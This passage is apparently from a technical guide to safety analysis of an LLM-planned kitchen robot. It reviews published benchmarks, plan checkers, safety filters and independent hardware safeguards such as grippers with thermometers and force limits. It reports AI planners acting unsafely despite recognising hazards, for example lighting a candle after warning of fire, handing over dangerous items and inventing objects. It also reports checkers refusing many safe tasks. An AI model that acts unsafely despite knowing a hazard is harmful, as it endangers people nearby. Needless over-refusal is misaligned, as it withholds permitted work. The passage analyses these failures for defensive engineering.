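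Cost limited the test of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100 examples, and the percentages imply only about 12 to 17 cases per hazard, so a difference of one case moves a figure by 6 to 8 percentage points. The set-up also helped the planner by giving it a correct record of the actions so far at every step and including an example of dealing with a hazard in its prompt. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues expect a wider gap between recognition and mitigation in real homes. However, they compared missing information with true information and never gave the model false text such as "pan, cold", so their results show the possible benefit of better perception but not how much harm a confident error does.

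*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a task that involved cutting fruit near a person. GPT-4o mini identified the danger to the person in all 100 runs, but never asked for help and finished every run in an unsafe state. GPT-4o also identified it every time, but asked for help in 88 runs and completed 80 safely. In another task, watering a plant near a power strip, GPT-4o mini recognised the electrical hazard in all 100 runs. In 52 of them, its first plan included a step to put the power strip somewhere safe, but no earlier step to pick it up. The strip therefore stayed where it was, and all 52 runs ended unsafe.

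DESPITE, the benchmark in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, removes perception. The planner receives a complete and true symbolic description, including facts such as a child being near the table, but is not told which actions are dangerous. A program then checks whether the plan reaches the goal and whether any step triggers a danger. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 per cent of the 1,044 tasks in the main test. Its plans were dangerous in 28.3 per cent of tasks according to the abstract and 28.7 per cent according to the main text. The difference equals the share of unworkable plans, so the higher figure probably includes them.

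The models' ability to plan was largely separate from their ability to avoid danger. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both completed over 90 per cent of the tasks, but 81.4 per cent of GPT-5's workable plans were safe, compared with 48.2 per cent of Claude's. Across all 23 models, the share of tasks completed safely was close to the rate at which the model could reach the goal multiplied by the rate at which it avoided danger. The kitchen planner has only six skills and will nearly always find a workable plan, so its safety depends mostly on how often it avoids danger.

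These tasks are harder than a kitchen robot's ordinary work, because the researchers selected them from 12,279 tasks on the basis that a panel of seven models failed them. The error rate of 28 per cent therefore can't be used as an estimate for the kitchen. However, the descriptions contained little irrelevant material. When the researchers added 2 to 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks, the share of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points. A scene description of a cluttered counter could have a similar effect.

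A planner can also add objects that the description does not contain. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on household tasks that did not match the scene, for instance by removing every object the task required. The correct response was to make no plan. In one of the two simulated environments, the share of non-existent objects in GPT-4o's output rose from 1.0 per cent with the original prompts to 36.8 per cent with mismatched ones. Across the experiments, mismatches raised the rate up to fortyfold. Telling a model which objects it had invented helped, but Llama 3 8B's rate only fell from 38.5 to 17.2 per cent.

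Some models invented nothing and still planned badly. When the washing machine was missing, one turned on the shower instead. If an employee in the staff kitchen asks for dish soap and there is none on the counter, the planner might offer the nearest bottle. The scene description would be correct, so an FMEA of its fields would not include the error.

All of these results come from superseded models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and the others in *HEAL*), whose successors may make far fewer such mistakes. The kitchen team should therefore not copy a published rate into its worksheet. It can measure the 1 per cent itself by giving its planner true descriptions of hot pans, with the instructions that employees actually use.

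### Checks on form and consistency

To set the detection rating, the team has to look at the available checks. The simplest ones test the form of a command. In the robot built by Hong and colleagues and described in August 2026, software first confirms that each command from the language model has all the required fields and that each field has the right type. It then confirms that values such as the tilt of a cup and the duration of pouring are within fixed limits, and that the named object exists in the scene model. After these checks, the motion planner looks for a path, which the software checks for reach and collisions.

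Checking that the object exists would stop a planner from using an invented washing machine, but not from using the shower, which does exist. No layer would stop the three kitchen errors either. "Hand over pan 2" has the right form, pan 2 is in the scene description, and the path is clear. The path can't be checked against the hidden hand because the hand has no entry in the scene description, and the drain cleaner passes as an ordinary bottle of soap.

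Hong and colleagues' experiments do not show how many errors these layers catch. When they removed the mechanism for retrying after a failure but left the checks on, average success on the pouring tasks fell from 72.5 to 25.0 per cent. No layer caught the one failure in their fruit test, a collision after the system misjudged a position.

A consistency check compares entries with each other or with earlier ones. The kitchen software could flag any pan labelled "cold" that was on a lit hob in the past half hour. This check may well catch SD-1, because it uses an earlier sighting that is not in the current image. It fails if the cameras did not record the pan on the hob, or if the software has since given the pan a new identity and lost its history.

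### Asking when something is unknown

A robot can ask a person for help when it lacks information. SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, does this using a language model and fixed rules. The model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, and software matches each one to a human-written template that lists conditions for preventing it. Under the fixed rules, SafeGate then rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, asks for help if critical information is missing or no template fits, and otherwise authorises the command.

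The benchmark included 100 unsafe commands and 83 safe ones. SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems, check commands or plans against constraints. The two general models received a prompt to authorise, reject or ask.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised, of 100 | Safe commands authorised, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 10 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
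| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |

SafeGate clearly had the best balance, but zero errors in 100 commands are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It also asked for clarification less often than its design suggests. On a further group of ambiguous commands, where asking was correct, it asked 28.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

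The benchmark took each scene description as correct. For the kitchen robot, a false entry such as "pan, cold, confidence 0.91" or "dish soap, full" contains no unknown to ask about. The team would first have to change what perception reports. Since a colour camera cannot measure temperature, the software could write "temperature unknown" for every pan whose temperature no sensor has measured.

That would replace a hidden error with a visible gap in the robot's information, but people would have to answer more questions. The kitchen handles 10,000 pans a year, or 40 per working day. If employees want the robot to hand over a fifth of them, it will ask about temperature eight times a day, and people may start saying "it's fine" without checking. The person who answers may not have used the hob either. But someone who holds a hand near the pan before answering gives the robot new information.

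SafeGate also monitors conditions while the robot works and halts it if a condition fails. After a halt, the monitor rejects every further action, so the kitchen robot could not put down a hot pan (P-6). The monitor checks the conditions against the current scene record, so a hot pan that the record still lists as cold would not trigger a halt.

### Logic checkers

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, present VIRF, which checks plans with formal logic instead of a language model's judgement. Its rules describe unsafe states, such as a running microwave that contains metal. Language models drafted 92 of these rules from safety documents, and three experts approved them in two days. The checker works through a plan as follows:

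1. It applies the effects of the next action to a stored description of the scene.
2. It tests whether any object now matches an unsafe state.
3. If one does, it tells the planner which step failed and which facts caused the problem.
4. The planner revises the plan, and the checker starts again.

In one example, the planner puts soup into the microwave in a metal pot. The checker reports that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, and the planner then pours the soup into a glass bowl. VIRF also avoids the closed-world assumption by treating a missing fact as unknown rather than false, and it can ask the user to supply the fact.

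Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on 210 simulated kitchen tasks. None of its final plans contained a hazardous action, compared with 11.9 per cent for the same language model planning in one attempt. VIRF met the goals of 77.3 per cent of tasks. A version that rejected plans without explaining why was equally safe but completed only 63.4 per cent. Its planner more often gave up on tasks it could have done safely. Even with explanations, VIRF refused 20.2 per cent of the safe tasks.

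The main test used a scene description that a person had checked and corrected. The language model without VIRF did not have that description, so some of VIRF's advantage may come from better information. Listing the safety rules in that model's prompt alone reduced its rate of hazardous plans to 0.9 per cent. Zero hazardous plans in 210 tasks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4 per cent if the tasks were independent.

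VIRF's own perception was much less reliable. Its object labels had an average accuracy score of 76.3 per cent in 30 simulated scenes. The score covers object names but not states such as "hot". Producing a description took 168 seconds on average. In that time a colleague could take a pan off the hob, and any entry for a hand would be long out of date.

Wu and colleagues separately tested VIRF with faulty scene descriptions. One described a plate as both plastic and metallic, another marked the contents of a spray bottle as unknown, and a third omitted the knife from a scene where the robot had to slice a tomato. VIRF responded safely every time, and they conclude that the logic is a robust safety net for perception failures.

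That conclusion is too broad, because each of these faults produced something a logical check could detect: a contradiction, a declared unknown, or a missing object that the plan needed. The kitchen errors produce none of these. A cold pan by the sink and a bottle of soap beside the tap are both consistent descriptions, and the undetected hand behind the cereal box is not an object that a plan to place a mug needs. Wu and colleagues also warn elsewhere in the paper that if a chemical bottle were overlooked, the checker would miss the danger.

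### Judges and simulations

A second language model can review the plan instead. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a planner with a separate critic produced hazardous plans in 7.6 per cent of tasks, about a third fewer than the plain planner. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues passed a judge's findings to the planner, with mixed results. With Qwen 3 VL 32B in both roles, the mitigation rate for appliance misuse rose from 0.7 to 71.1 per cent, but the rate for fire hazards fell from 71.2 to 43.7 per cent. Most of their models also reported hazards in over half of the scenes where the researchers had not placed any.

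A warning counts as detection only if it changes what the robot does. In Zhang and colleagues' test of lighting a candle with no flammable material nearby, GPT-4o reported a fire hazard in its first answer in 88 of 100 runs, but still lit the candle in all 88. The warnings were false alarms, so no harm resulted. If the hazard had been real, an analyst who counted warnings would have recorded 88 detections even though the robot had started a fire each time.

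*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) builds a simulation from the robot's own map of its surroundings and runs the plan there before the robot acts. A language model judge then compares the simulated scene before and after the plan. The simulation can stop a plan that tries to pick up a second object while the gripper is full, and the judge can flag a result that is useless or dangerous. This feedback improved the success of three GPT-5 planners by an average of about 39 per cent.

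The rehearsal would reveal no problem with the hot pan, because the simulated pan would be cold. A more realistic simulation would give the same result unless it also had a better source for the pan's temperature.

### Why the same description gives the same mistake

Suppose a checker sees only the description *x*, for example "pan, by the sink, cold, confidence 0.91". Whether it raises an alarm can depend on *x* and perhaps on chance, but not on the true temperature, which it has no way of knowing. Therefore:

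P(alarm | *x*, pan is hot) = P(alarm | *x*, pan is cold)

To stop 90 per cent of the hot pans with this description, the checker must also stop 90 per cent of the cold pans that share it. If all "cold" entries in the kitchen read alike, catching 27 of the 30 hot pans would also cause false alarms for 8,100 of the 9,000 cold ones. This holds however well the checker reasons, whether it is a rule, a proof system or a newer language model.

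A checker can do better when the descriptions of hot pans wrongly reported as cold differ from those of pans that really are cold. If the misreported pans tend to have lower confidence values, or to stand nearer the hob, a rule about confidence or position will stop a larger share of them than of the cold pans. The checker can then draw on information in the description that the planner did not use, though it still cannot recover information that perception never recorded.

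The zero rates for SafeGate and VIRF therefore apply to the planner's errors and not to perception's. The kitchen figures show the difference.

| Change to the robot | Hot handovers caused by wrong descriptions | Hot handovers despite true descriptions | Total per 1,000 hot pans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| Perfect perception | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Perfect plan checker, same perception | 6 | 0 | 6 |
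| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the plan checker would help more than better perception, although it does nothing for SD-1. If the planner handed over only 0.1 per cent of the pans reported to it as hot, planner error would cause about 1 of the 7 handovers, and better perception would help more. The table leaves out faulty execution, such as an old command that runs after the situation has changed.

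### Turning the estimates into ratings

The team can now set scales for the two empty columns. It uses only even numbers, because its estimates do not justify finer steps.

| Rating | Occurrence: events per robot per year, before any check | Detection: share of these errors that pass the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than 100 | More than 90%, or not measured |
| 8 | 10 to 100 | 50 to 90% |
| 6 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 50% |
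| 4 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10% |
| 2 | Less than 0.1 | Less than 1% |

An event is an error combined with a plan that makes it dangerous. The team has to estimate how often events occur with the checks switched off. Otherwise, a check that halves the number of handovers would lower both the occurrence rating and the detection rating, and the team would count its effect twice.

| Row and plan | Severity | Estimate per year | Occurrence | Detection |
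|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-1: hands over the hot pan | 10 | 1,000 hot pans × 3% reported cold × 20% handed over = 6 | 6 | 10 |
| SD-2a: places a mug behind the box | 9 | 5,000 placements × 0.1% with a hidden hand in the way = 5 | 6 | 10 |
| SD-2b: places a knife behind the box | 10 | 200 placements × 0.1% = 0.2 | 4 | 10 |
| SD-3: leaves the drain cleaner by the sink | 10 | 20 bottles with hidden labels × 40% reported as soap × 50% left by the sink = 4 | 6 | 10 |

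The hidden hand needs a different calculation from the pan because perception produces no entry to compare with the truth. The team has to watch the counter from a second angle and count how often a hand is in a space that the robot's cameras cannot see.

All four rows get a 10 for detection, because every check on the robot uses the description that contains the error. Adding SafeGate or VIRF would not change these ratings, though either could improve the ratings in a separate FMEA of the planner. The rule about recent use of the hob could lower the rating for SD-1. If the cameras saw 70 per cent of the hot pans while they were on the hob, and the rule worked each time, 30 per cent of the errors would go undetected and the rating would fall to 6. A temperature sensor in the gripper, or a protective stop with its own sensor, could lower it further.

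The team should test any such improvement with planted errors. It takes recorded scenes of pans that a thermometer showed to be hot, changes only the entry for the pan's state to "cold", and counts how many handovers the checks stop. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 10 per cent of such errors get through, the team needs at least 29 independent cases without a miss. For fewer than 1 per cent, it needs at least 299. It should also run the checks on pans that really are cold, because a rule that blocks every handover would pass the first test.

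Some errors will be of kinds that nobody thought to plant, so the team has to keep measuring once the robot is at work. At four hot pans a day, the team can check 300 in 75 working days. If perception reports all 300 correctly, its confusion rate is probably below 1 per cent, provided the 300 are not the same few pans seen repeatedly.

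## Placing independent safety functions

Four rows of the kitchen team's worksheet each describe an error that could injure someone and that neither the existing checks nor a better plan checker would catch. For each row, the team has to either add a safety function that works without the scene description or change the robot's job.

### A rule for deciding where

The team can ask three questions about each row:

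1. Is the severity 9 or 10, the ratings the team reserved for injuries?
2. Does every existing control depend on the scene description, or on the cameras and networks that produce it?
3. If both answers are yes, can a device measure the dangerous condition, or limit the harm, without that information?

If such a device exists, the team builds a safety function around it. Otherwise, the team removes the hazard or takes the task away from the robot.

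The rule does not use the occurrence rating, because the team estimates that rating partly from tests of the same perception network. If those tests contained too few hot pans, the estimate could be much too low. Without the rating, the rule may require hardware for an error that would happen once a century. To make an exception, a team needs evidence from a source other than those tests, such as a count of how often people reach behind objects on the counter.

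The safety function should trigger on the true state named in the unsafe control action, measured as directly as possible. For HO-1, handing over an object hot enough to burn, that state is the object's temperature. A trigger such as "perception reports low confidence" would make the function depend on perception again.

### Five tests of independence

A safety function is independent if whatever makes the planner's belief wrong does not also disable the function. The team can look for five things that the planner and the function might share.

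| Possible link | Question | A design that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Would the function still work if something blocked or misled the cameras? | A second network looks for hands in the same images |
| Computer | Would it still work if the planner's computer froze? | The gripper has a thermometer, but the planner's computer reads it |
| Model | Does it avoid the perception network and the data that trained it? | A new camera above the counter feeds a copy of the network |
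| Power | If a voltage drop disturbed the cameras, would the function still work or bring the robot to a safe state? | The drop also switches off a scanner, and the arm keeps moving |
| Assumption | Could one false idea about the kitchen defeat both? | A rule treats pans as cold unless they were recently on the hob, and someone takes one out of the oven |

The last link is the hardest to find because it does not appear on a wiring diagram. In the oven example, the people who labelled the training images and the engineers who wrote the rule both assumed that pans get hot only on the hob. Someone who uses the kitchen might notice the mistake sooner than a software reviewer would.

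ISO 13849-1 requires designs with duplicate channels to pass a points-based check for common causes of failure. This check covers whether one event could disable both channels of the safety function. A function could pass it and still rely on the same false information as the planner, so the team also needs to check for that shared dependence.

Operating modes matter too: in Tempe, the Volvo's own emergency braking was off in self-driving mode.

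### The hidden hand

Robot designers have two established ways to protect a person the planner fails to account for. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as a person comes near. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure anyone.

The team could monitor separation with a laser scanner mounted on the robot's base and connected to a separate safety controller. The scanner could detect the colleague's legs in front of the counter, so it would not have to detect the hand behind the cereal box. This works only if everyone who can reach behind the box stands within the scanner's field. That would not be true if the wall had a serving hatch, because someone could reach through it from outside the field.

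The scanner has to trigger the stop early enough. The required distance is the sum of how far the person walks before the arm stops, how far the arm moves in that time, and a margin:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T* + *v*/*a*) + *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v* the arm's speed, *T* the delay before braking starts, *a* the braking rate and *C* the margin. Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, starts to brake after 0.1 seconds and slows at 2.5 metres per second squared. It needs 0.3 seconds and 10 cm to stop, including the delay. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 48 cm in that time. The margin is 85 cm, because a hand can be an arm's length ahead of the legs that the scanner detects. The total is 1.43 metres.

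An extra delay of 200 milliseconds lets the person walk another 32 cm and the arm move another 10 cm, so the distance grows to 1.85 metres. An overloaded computer or a slow radio link could cause such a delay without any component failing.

The team could keep the original distance and slow the arm instead. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for the highest permitted speed at a distance *d*:

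*v*ₘₐₓ = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*d* − *C*)) − *aT* − *v*ₕ

At 1.43 metres, the formula gives the arm a speed of 0.5 metres per second with the original delay. Adding 200 milliseconds, a delay too short for anyone to notice, would reduce that to about 0.1 metres per second.

Separation monitoring can also leave the robot with little time to work. The kitchen's employees stand at the counter for much of the day, so a robot that stopped whenever one of them came within 1.43 metres would rarely be able to clear it. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, an arm with conventional monitoring completed 41 rounds of a pick-and-place task and moved at 15 per cent of its planned speed on average. A controller that also predicted the person's movement and let the arm leave its path to avoid them completed 994 rounds. But an arm that swerves could hit something else or confuse the people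 nearby.

Force limiting suits the counter better. The safety controller limits the force of the motors at all times, and padding spreads the force of any contact over more skin. Neither measure depends on detecting where the hand is. If the gripper presses against the hand, the controller stops the arm and lets it go slack instead of pulling it back.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 can again serve as guidance. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes contact that traps a body part from an impact after which the part can move away. The company that installs an industrial robot must measure force and pressure, and assess contact with the face or head separately. A hand caught between the cereal box and the wall is trapped, so the kitchen team should test that case with a measuring device in place of the hand.

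No practical force limit makes a knife safe, because the edge concentrates even a small force on a tiny area. The knife row also had the highest required performance level, PL e. The team could use the scanner and accept the frequent stops, but it is simpler to forbid the robot to pick up knives and let employees put them away. The scanner is still useful when the robot drives across the room or carries something heavy, because force limits on the arm do not make a moving base harmless.

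### The hot pan

The direct way to prevent HO-1 is to measure the pan's temperature in the gripper and block the handover if the pan is too hot. The team can take the limit from ISO 13732, a standard on contact with hot and cold surfaces, which ISO 10218 now cites.

One temperature sensor has to measure the body of the pan. The gripper holds the handle, which may be cool while the rest is at 150°C, and the recipient may take hold of the rim. An infrared sensor is fast, but it can read far too low on polished metal, which gives off little infrared radiation. A probe that touches the metal avoids this error but needs time to warm up. The team could fit both and treat the pan as hot if either sensor reports a high temperature, if the two disagree, or if either gives no reading.

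The safety controller must be able to keep the gripper closed and the arm away from the recipient, whatever the planner commands. It must still let the robot put the pan down, because a robot that froze would hold the hot pan within someone's reach (P-6). The heat-proof stand's position also comes from the scene description, which could be wrong. A weight switch under the stand could confirm that the pan is resting there before the gripper opens.

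The thermometer would prevent more burns than better perception or a better plan checker, because it measures the pan itself, so it catches both wrong descriptions and the planner's mistakes. If it missed 1 per cent of the estimated 15.7 hot handovers a year, about 0.16 would remain, or one every six years. It would also block an old "hand over" command that ran after the gripper had picked up the pan. It would not stop a colleague from grabbing the pan as the robot carried it past, so the robot also needs a warning light or a covered route to the stand.

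### The drain cleaner

No simple sensor can tell drain cleaner from dish soap in a closed bottle. The two weigh about the same, a gas detector has nothing to measure, and a camera cannot read a label that faces the wall. The answer to the third question in the rule is therefore no, and the team has to change the situation.

Employees could keep chemicals in a locked cupboard that the robot cannot access. That removes the hazard on most days, but someone will eventually leave a bottle out. The team can also restrict the task so that the robot never moves bottles. A milder restriction would allow it to move only containers with a company tag, which a reader in the gripper detects at close range.

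With the tag, the robot moves only bottles that someone has approved, rather than every bottle that perception fails to recognise as dangerous. The scheme fails if someone refills a tagged soap bottle with drain cleaner. If the team relies on the tag reader to enforce the restriction, the reader becomes part of a safety function and, unlike a padlock, needs a performance level, which the risk graph set at d for this row.

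### What a performance level measures

For each performance level, ISO 13849-1 limits the rate of dangerous failures, which leave the safety function unable to act when needed. Level c allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours, level d fewer than one per million, and level e fewer than one per ten million.

A neural network that detects people is nowhere near these rates if its misses count as failures. Suppose it misses 2 per cent of the people it should detect, in line with the 98 per cent target for Negri's warehouse robot, and the robot encounters ten people an hour:

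0.02 × 10 = 0.2 misses per hour

That is 200,000 times the limit for level d.

The comparison is only illustrative. Negri's target refers to a share of test scenarios, which may differ a lot from the share of real encounters, and most misses would injure nobody. The two rates also measure different things, because the performance level concerns faults such as a broken wire or a stuck relay, while a network can miss a person when all its hardware works. Running the network on a computer that met level d would leave the 2 per cent unchanged.

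The network would need a miss rate below one in ten million to miss fewer than one person per million hours at ten encounters an hour. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million independent test encounters without a miss, or over 340 years of continuous testing at that rate of encounters.

A safety laser scanner avoids much of this problem because detecting any object of a certain size within a certain range is easier than recognising a person. The manufacturer can test this detection under defined conditions. The scanner still has blind spots, and it may stop the robot for a chair as readily as for a person's leg.

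Hartmann and colleagues explain that under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the required level depends on the robot's class. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second, and its safety functions need level b. Every other robot is Class II and needs level d. The kitchen robot's arm moves at twice the maximum Class I speed, so level d is a sensible minimum for its force limit, although the risk graph gave only level c in the row for the mug.

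Other requirements in the new edition address the weak points of the kitchen design. The formulas for separation distance, which used to be in a separate technical specification, are now binding. The arm must hold a safe position if the power fails, which matters when it is carrying a hot pan. Changes to the safety settings must leave a trace, for instance through a checksum, a number computed from the settings that changes when they do. The manual must state the performance level and response time of every safety function. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) applies these duties to installation, operation, maintenance and decommissioning.

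### When cutting the power is dangerous

Most machines become safe when they lose power. A wheeled robot stops, and brakes hold its arm in place. But a humanoid robot that loses power mid-step falls over, possibly onto the person the emergency stop was meant to protect.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined this problem at Siemens in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. A Unitree G1 robot carried a small cube between two points in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell, with a light curtain guarding the open side. If someone broke the beam, a safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio, and the robot had to come to a balanced standstill.

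They compared this arrangement with a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop. The failure rate of a safety function is the sum of the failure rates of its links.

| Link | Reference design | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button and safety input | 0.9 | Established methods can give a rate |
| Decision | Safety controller | 5.0 | Established methods can give a rate |
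| Reaction | Two relays that cut the power | 1.45 | Unknown |
| Total | Level e | 7.35 | Unknown |

In the humanoid, a radio receiver on an ordinary computer and the manufacturer's balancing software replace the relays. Nobody has established a failure rate for either, so the chain has no performance level, however good the light curtain is. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. They also programmed the robot to stop for obstacles that its onboard laser sensor detected, but did not count this function in the safety argument because they had not shown that it was independent.

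A stop can also be too abrupt. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. Trying to freeze at once could topple it.

This makes the stopping time long and variable. For fixed safeguards such as light curtains, ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance at *S* = *KT* + *C*, where *K* is 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 for a reaching hand. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total time *T* at about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1.0 second for the robot to stop. The curtain would then have to be at least 1.76 metres from the robot, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side.

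Even that may be too short. Their total appears to include 39 milliseconds for the radio link, the longest delay measured, but the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. A worst-case calculation should use the longest delay the design permits, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds and the distance to about 2.04 metres.

Ding and colleagues tested radio link failure by interrupting the link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. None of the twelve trials ended in a fall, but the fall rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They left the full curve of stopping distance against speed, and the rate of false stops, to a later study.

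The kitchen robot has wheels and brakes, so it does not have this balance problem, but its design also wrongly assumes that stopping is always safe. Cutting the power while the gripper traps a hand could lock the arm in place, and doing so while the robot holds a hot pan leaves the pan in the air. The team should therefore define a safe state for each skill, and the gripper should keep its hold without power.

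### Safety filters that learn

A safety filter is software that checks each action just before the robot carries it out and replaces any that looks dangerous. Some recent filters learn what is dangerous from camera images, so they can cover events that no simple sensor measures, such as a vase tipping over. They might therefore seem a good way to handle the drain cleaner hazard.

Many of these filters use a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after an action. A second network estimates how far the predicted future is from failure, and the filter intervenes if the estimate falls below a threshold. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how this fails when the predictions are wrong. In a simulation, a car entered a slippery area that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. One filter compared several predictions and treated disagreement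 among them as a warning. The predictions were similar but all wrong, so the filter registered little uncertainty until the car hit an obstacle.

Their own filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes a moment later. If recent errors are large, it widens the range of possible states around the prediction and acts on the worst one. They tested it on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera data were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as theirs.

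The improved filter would still let the kitchen robot hand over the hot pan. It measures the gap between the predicted and observed scenes, and it would find none because the model predicts a cold-looking pan and the camera shows one. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. Their mathematical result limits how often the prediction error exceeds the range the filter considers, not how often accidents happen.

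The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lets the user state in words what the robot must avoid. It reduced violations in simulated tasks and partly transferred to constraints that were not in its training data. It interprets the images and the instruction with part of π0.5, a vision-language-action model. In a robot that also chose its actions with π0.5, the filter would fail the sensor and model tests in the table above, because one misinterpretation could affect both the filter and the choice of actions. Tabbara and colleagues present the filter as an extra layer during operation, which is a reasonable use. It can reduce how often the robot enters an unsafe state, but the thermometer and the force limit must work without it.

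### Standards and law in late 2026

Published guidance already covers the arrangement used in the kitchen. Technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, but it is informative and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC is preparing a fuller technical specification, TS 22440. The proposal for Part 2, which gives guidance, covers the same use of conventional safety functions. Part 3, which collects examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

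Two robot standards were also unfinished in June 2026. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, including humanoids like the one at Siemens. ISO had begun consulting on the committee draft, a fairly early stage. The revision of ISO 13482, which will replace the 2014 edition, was almost complete, and ISO had registered the final draft for approval. It covers service robots in personal and commercial use and is the closest match for the kitchen robot.

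The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, according to RISE's *Webinar* page on the new rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, so a manufacturer should not need two separate conformity assessments, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. Instead, the European Commission is to set health and safety requirements for such systems under the Machinery Regulation, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

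Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards, and its failure can kill people. This objection matters most when a network is itself the safety function. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that the Machinery Regulation also covers software used as a safety component, and that much depends on how the regulation treats systems that keep learning. A thermometer with a fixed limit raises none of these questions, which is a practical reason to prefer it where it is sufficient.

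### Testing with false descriptions

The team can test independence directly by giving the planner a false description while the real scene stays dangerous. This test uses the whole robot rather than recorded scenes, with dummies in place of people.

| False information | Real scene | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| The pan's state changes to "cold" | The gripper holds a pan at 150°C, and a dummy hand is waiting | The robot keeps hold of the pan and puts it on the stand |
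| The entry for the hand disappears | A force gauge is behind the cereal box | Force and pressure stay within the limits, and the arm then goes slack |
| All entries for people disappear | A pair of dummy legs moves towards the robot as it crosses the room | The robot stops before contact |
| Untagged drain cleaner appears as "dish soap" | A bottle of water has its label to the wall and no tag | The robot leaves the bottle where it is |
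| Scene updates stop | Each of the scenes above | The same result as above |

The tester first confirms that the planner has accepted the false entry and issued the dangerous command. Without this check, the test could pass with the thermometer disconnected because the planner withheld the command.

The next round tests the safety functions. The tester unplugs a temperature sensor, covers the scanner, freezes the planner's computer and cuts the power, each time while the robot is holding something. Ding and colleagues planned to interrupt their humanoid while it walked, picked up the cube and put it down, with 20 to 30 trials each. The kitchen team can likewise interrupt every skill, because a stop that is safe when the gripper is empty may be unsafe when it is holding something.

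Thirty trials can reveal a wrong connection or a missing case, but they are far too few to demonstrate level d. For that, the team needs the manufacturers' failure data for each component and a calculation like the one for the Siemens reference design.

The team should also count false alarms. A thermometer that blocks lukewarm pans will annoy employees, and someone may eventually bypass it.

### Repeating the analysis after a change

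The analysis covers one robot running particular software in one kitchen. If any of these changes, the team may need to update only a few figures or restart the analysis from the first step.

| Change | What it can affect | What the team repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New perception network | Which objects it confuses, and what a confidence of 0.91 means | Error rates, confidence rule, worksheet ratings |
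| New planner model or prompt | How often it hands over a pan described as hot or cold | Planner tests, loss scenarios, occurrence ratings |
| New skill, such as cutting | The list of dangerous commands | STPA from the hazards onwards, then the worksheet |
| Different kitchen | Who is present, where they stand, what gets hot | Everything, starting with the losses |
| Faster arm or new gripper | Stopping time and contact force | Distance calculation and force measurements |
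| New wiring or safety settings | Independence itself | The five tests and all the trials with false descriptions |

A prompt change is easy to overlook, because nobody has to open the robot or install anything. Adding a sentence such as "be as helpful as possible" to the prompt could make the planner hand over more pans. If the planner runs on a provider's server, the model may change without the kitchen team knowing. The team should ask for a fixed version, or rerun a standard set of tests at regular intervals.

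Independent safety functions make these updates easier to manage, though they do not remove the need for new estimates. Suppose a new perception network reports 10 per cent of hot pans as cold instead of 3 per cent. The planner then attempts about 29 hot handovers a year instead of 15.7. The thermometer is unaffected, but if it still misses 1 per cent of these handovers, someone receives a hot pan about every three and a half years instead of every six.
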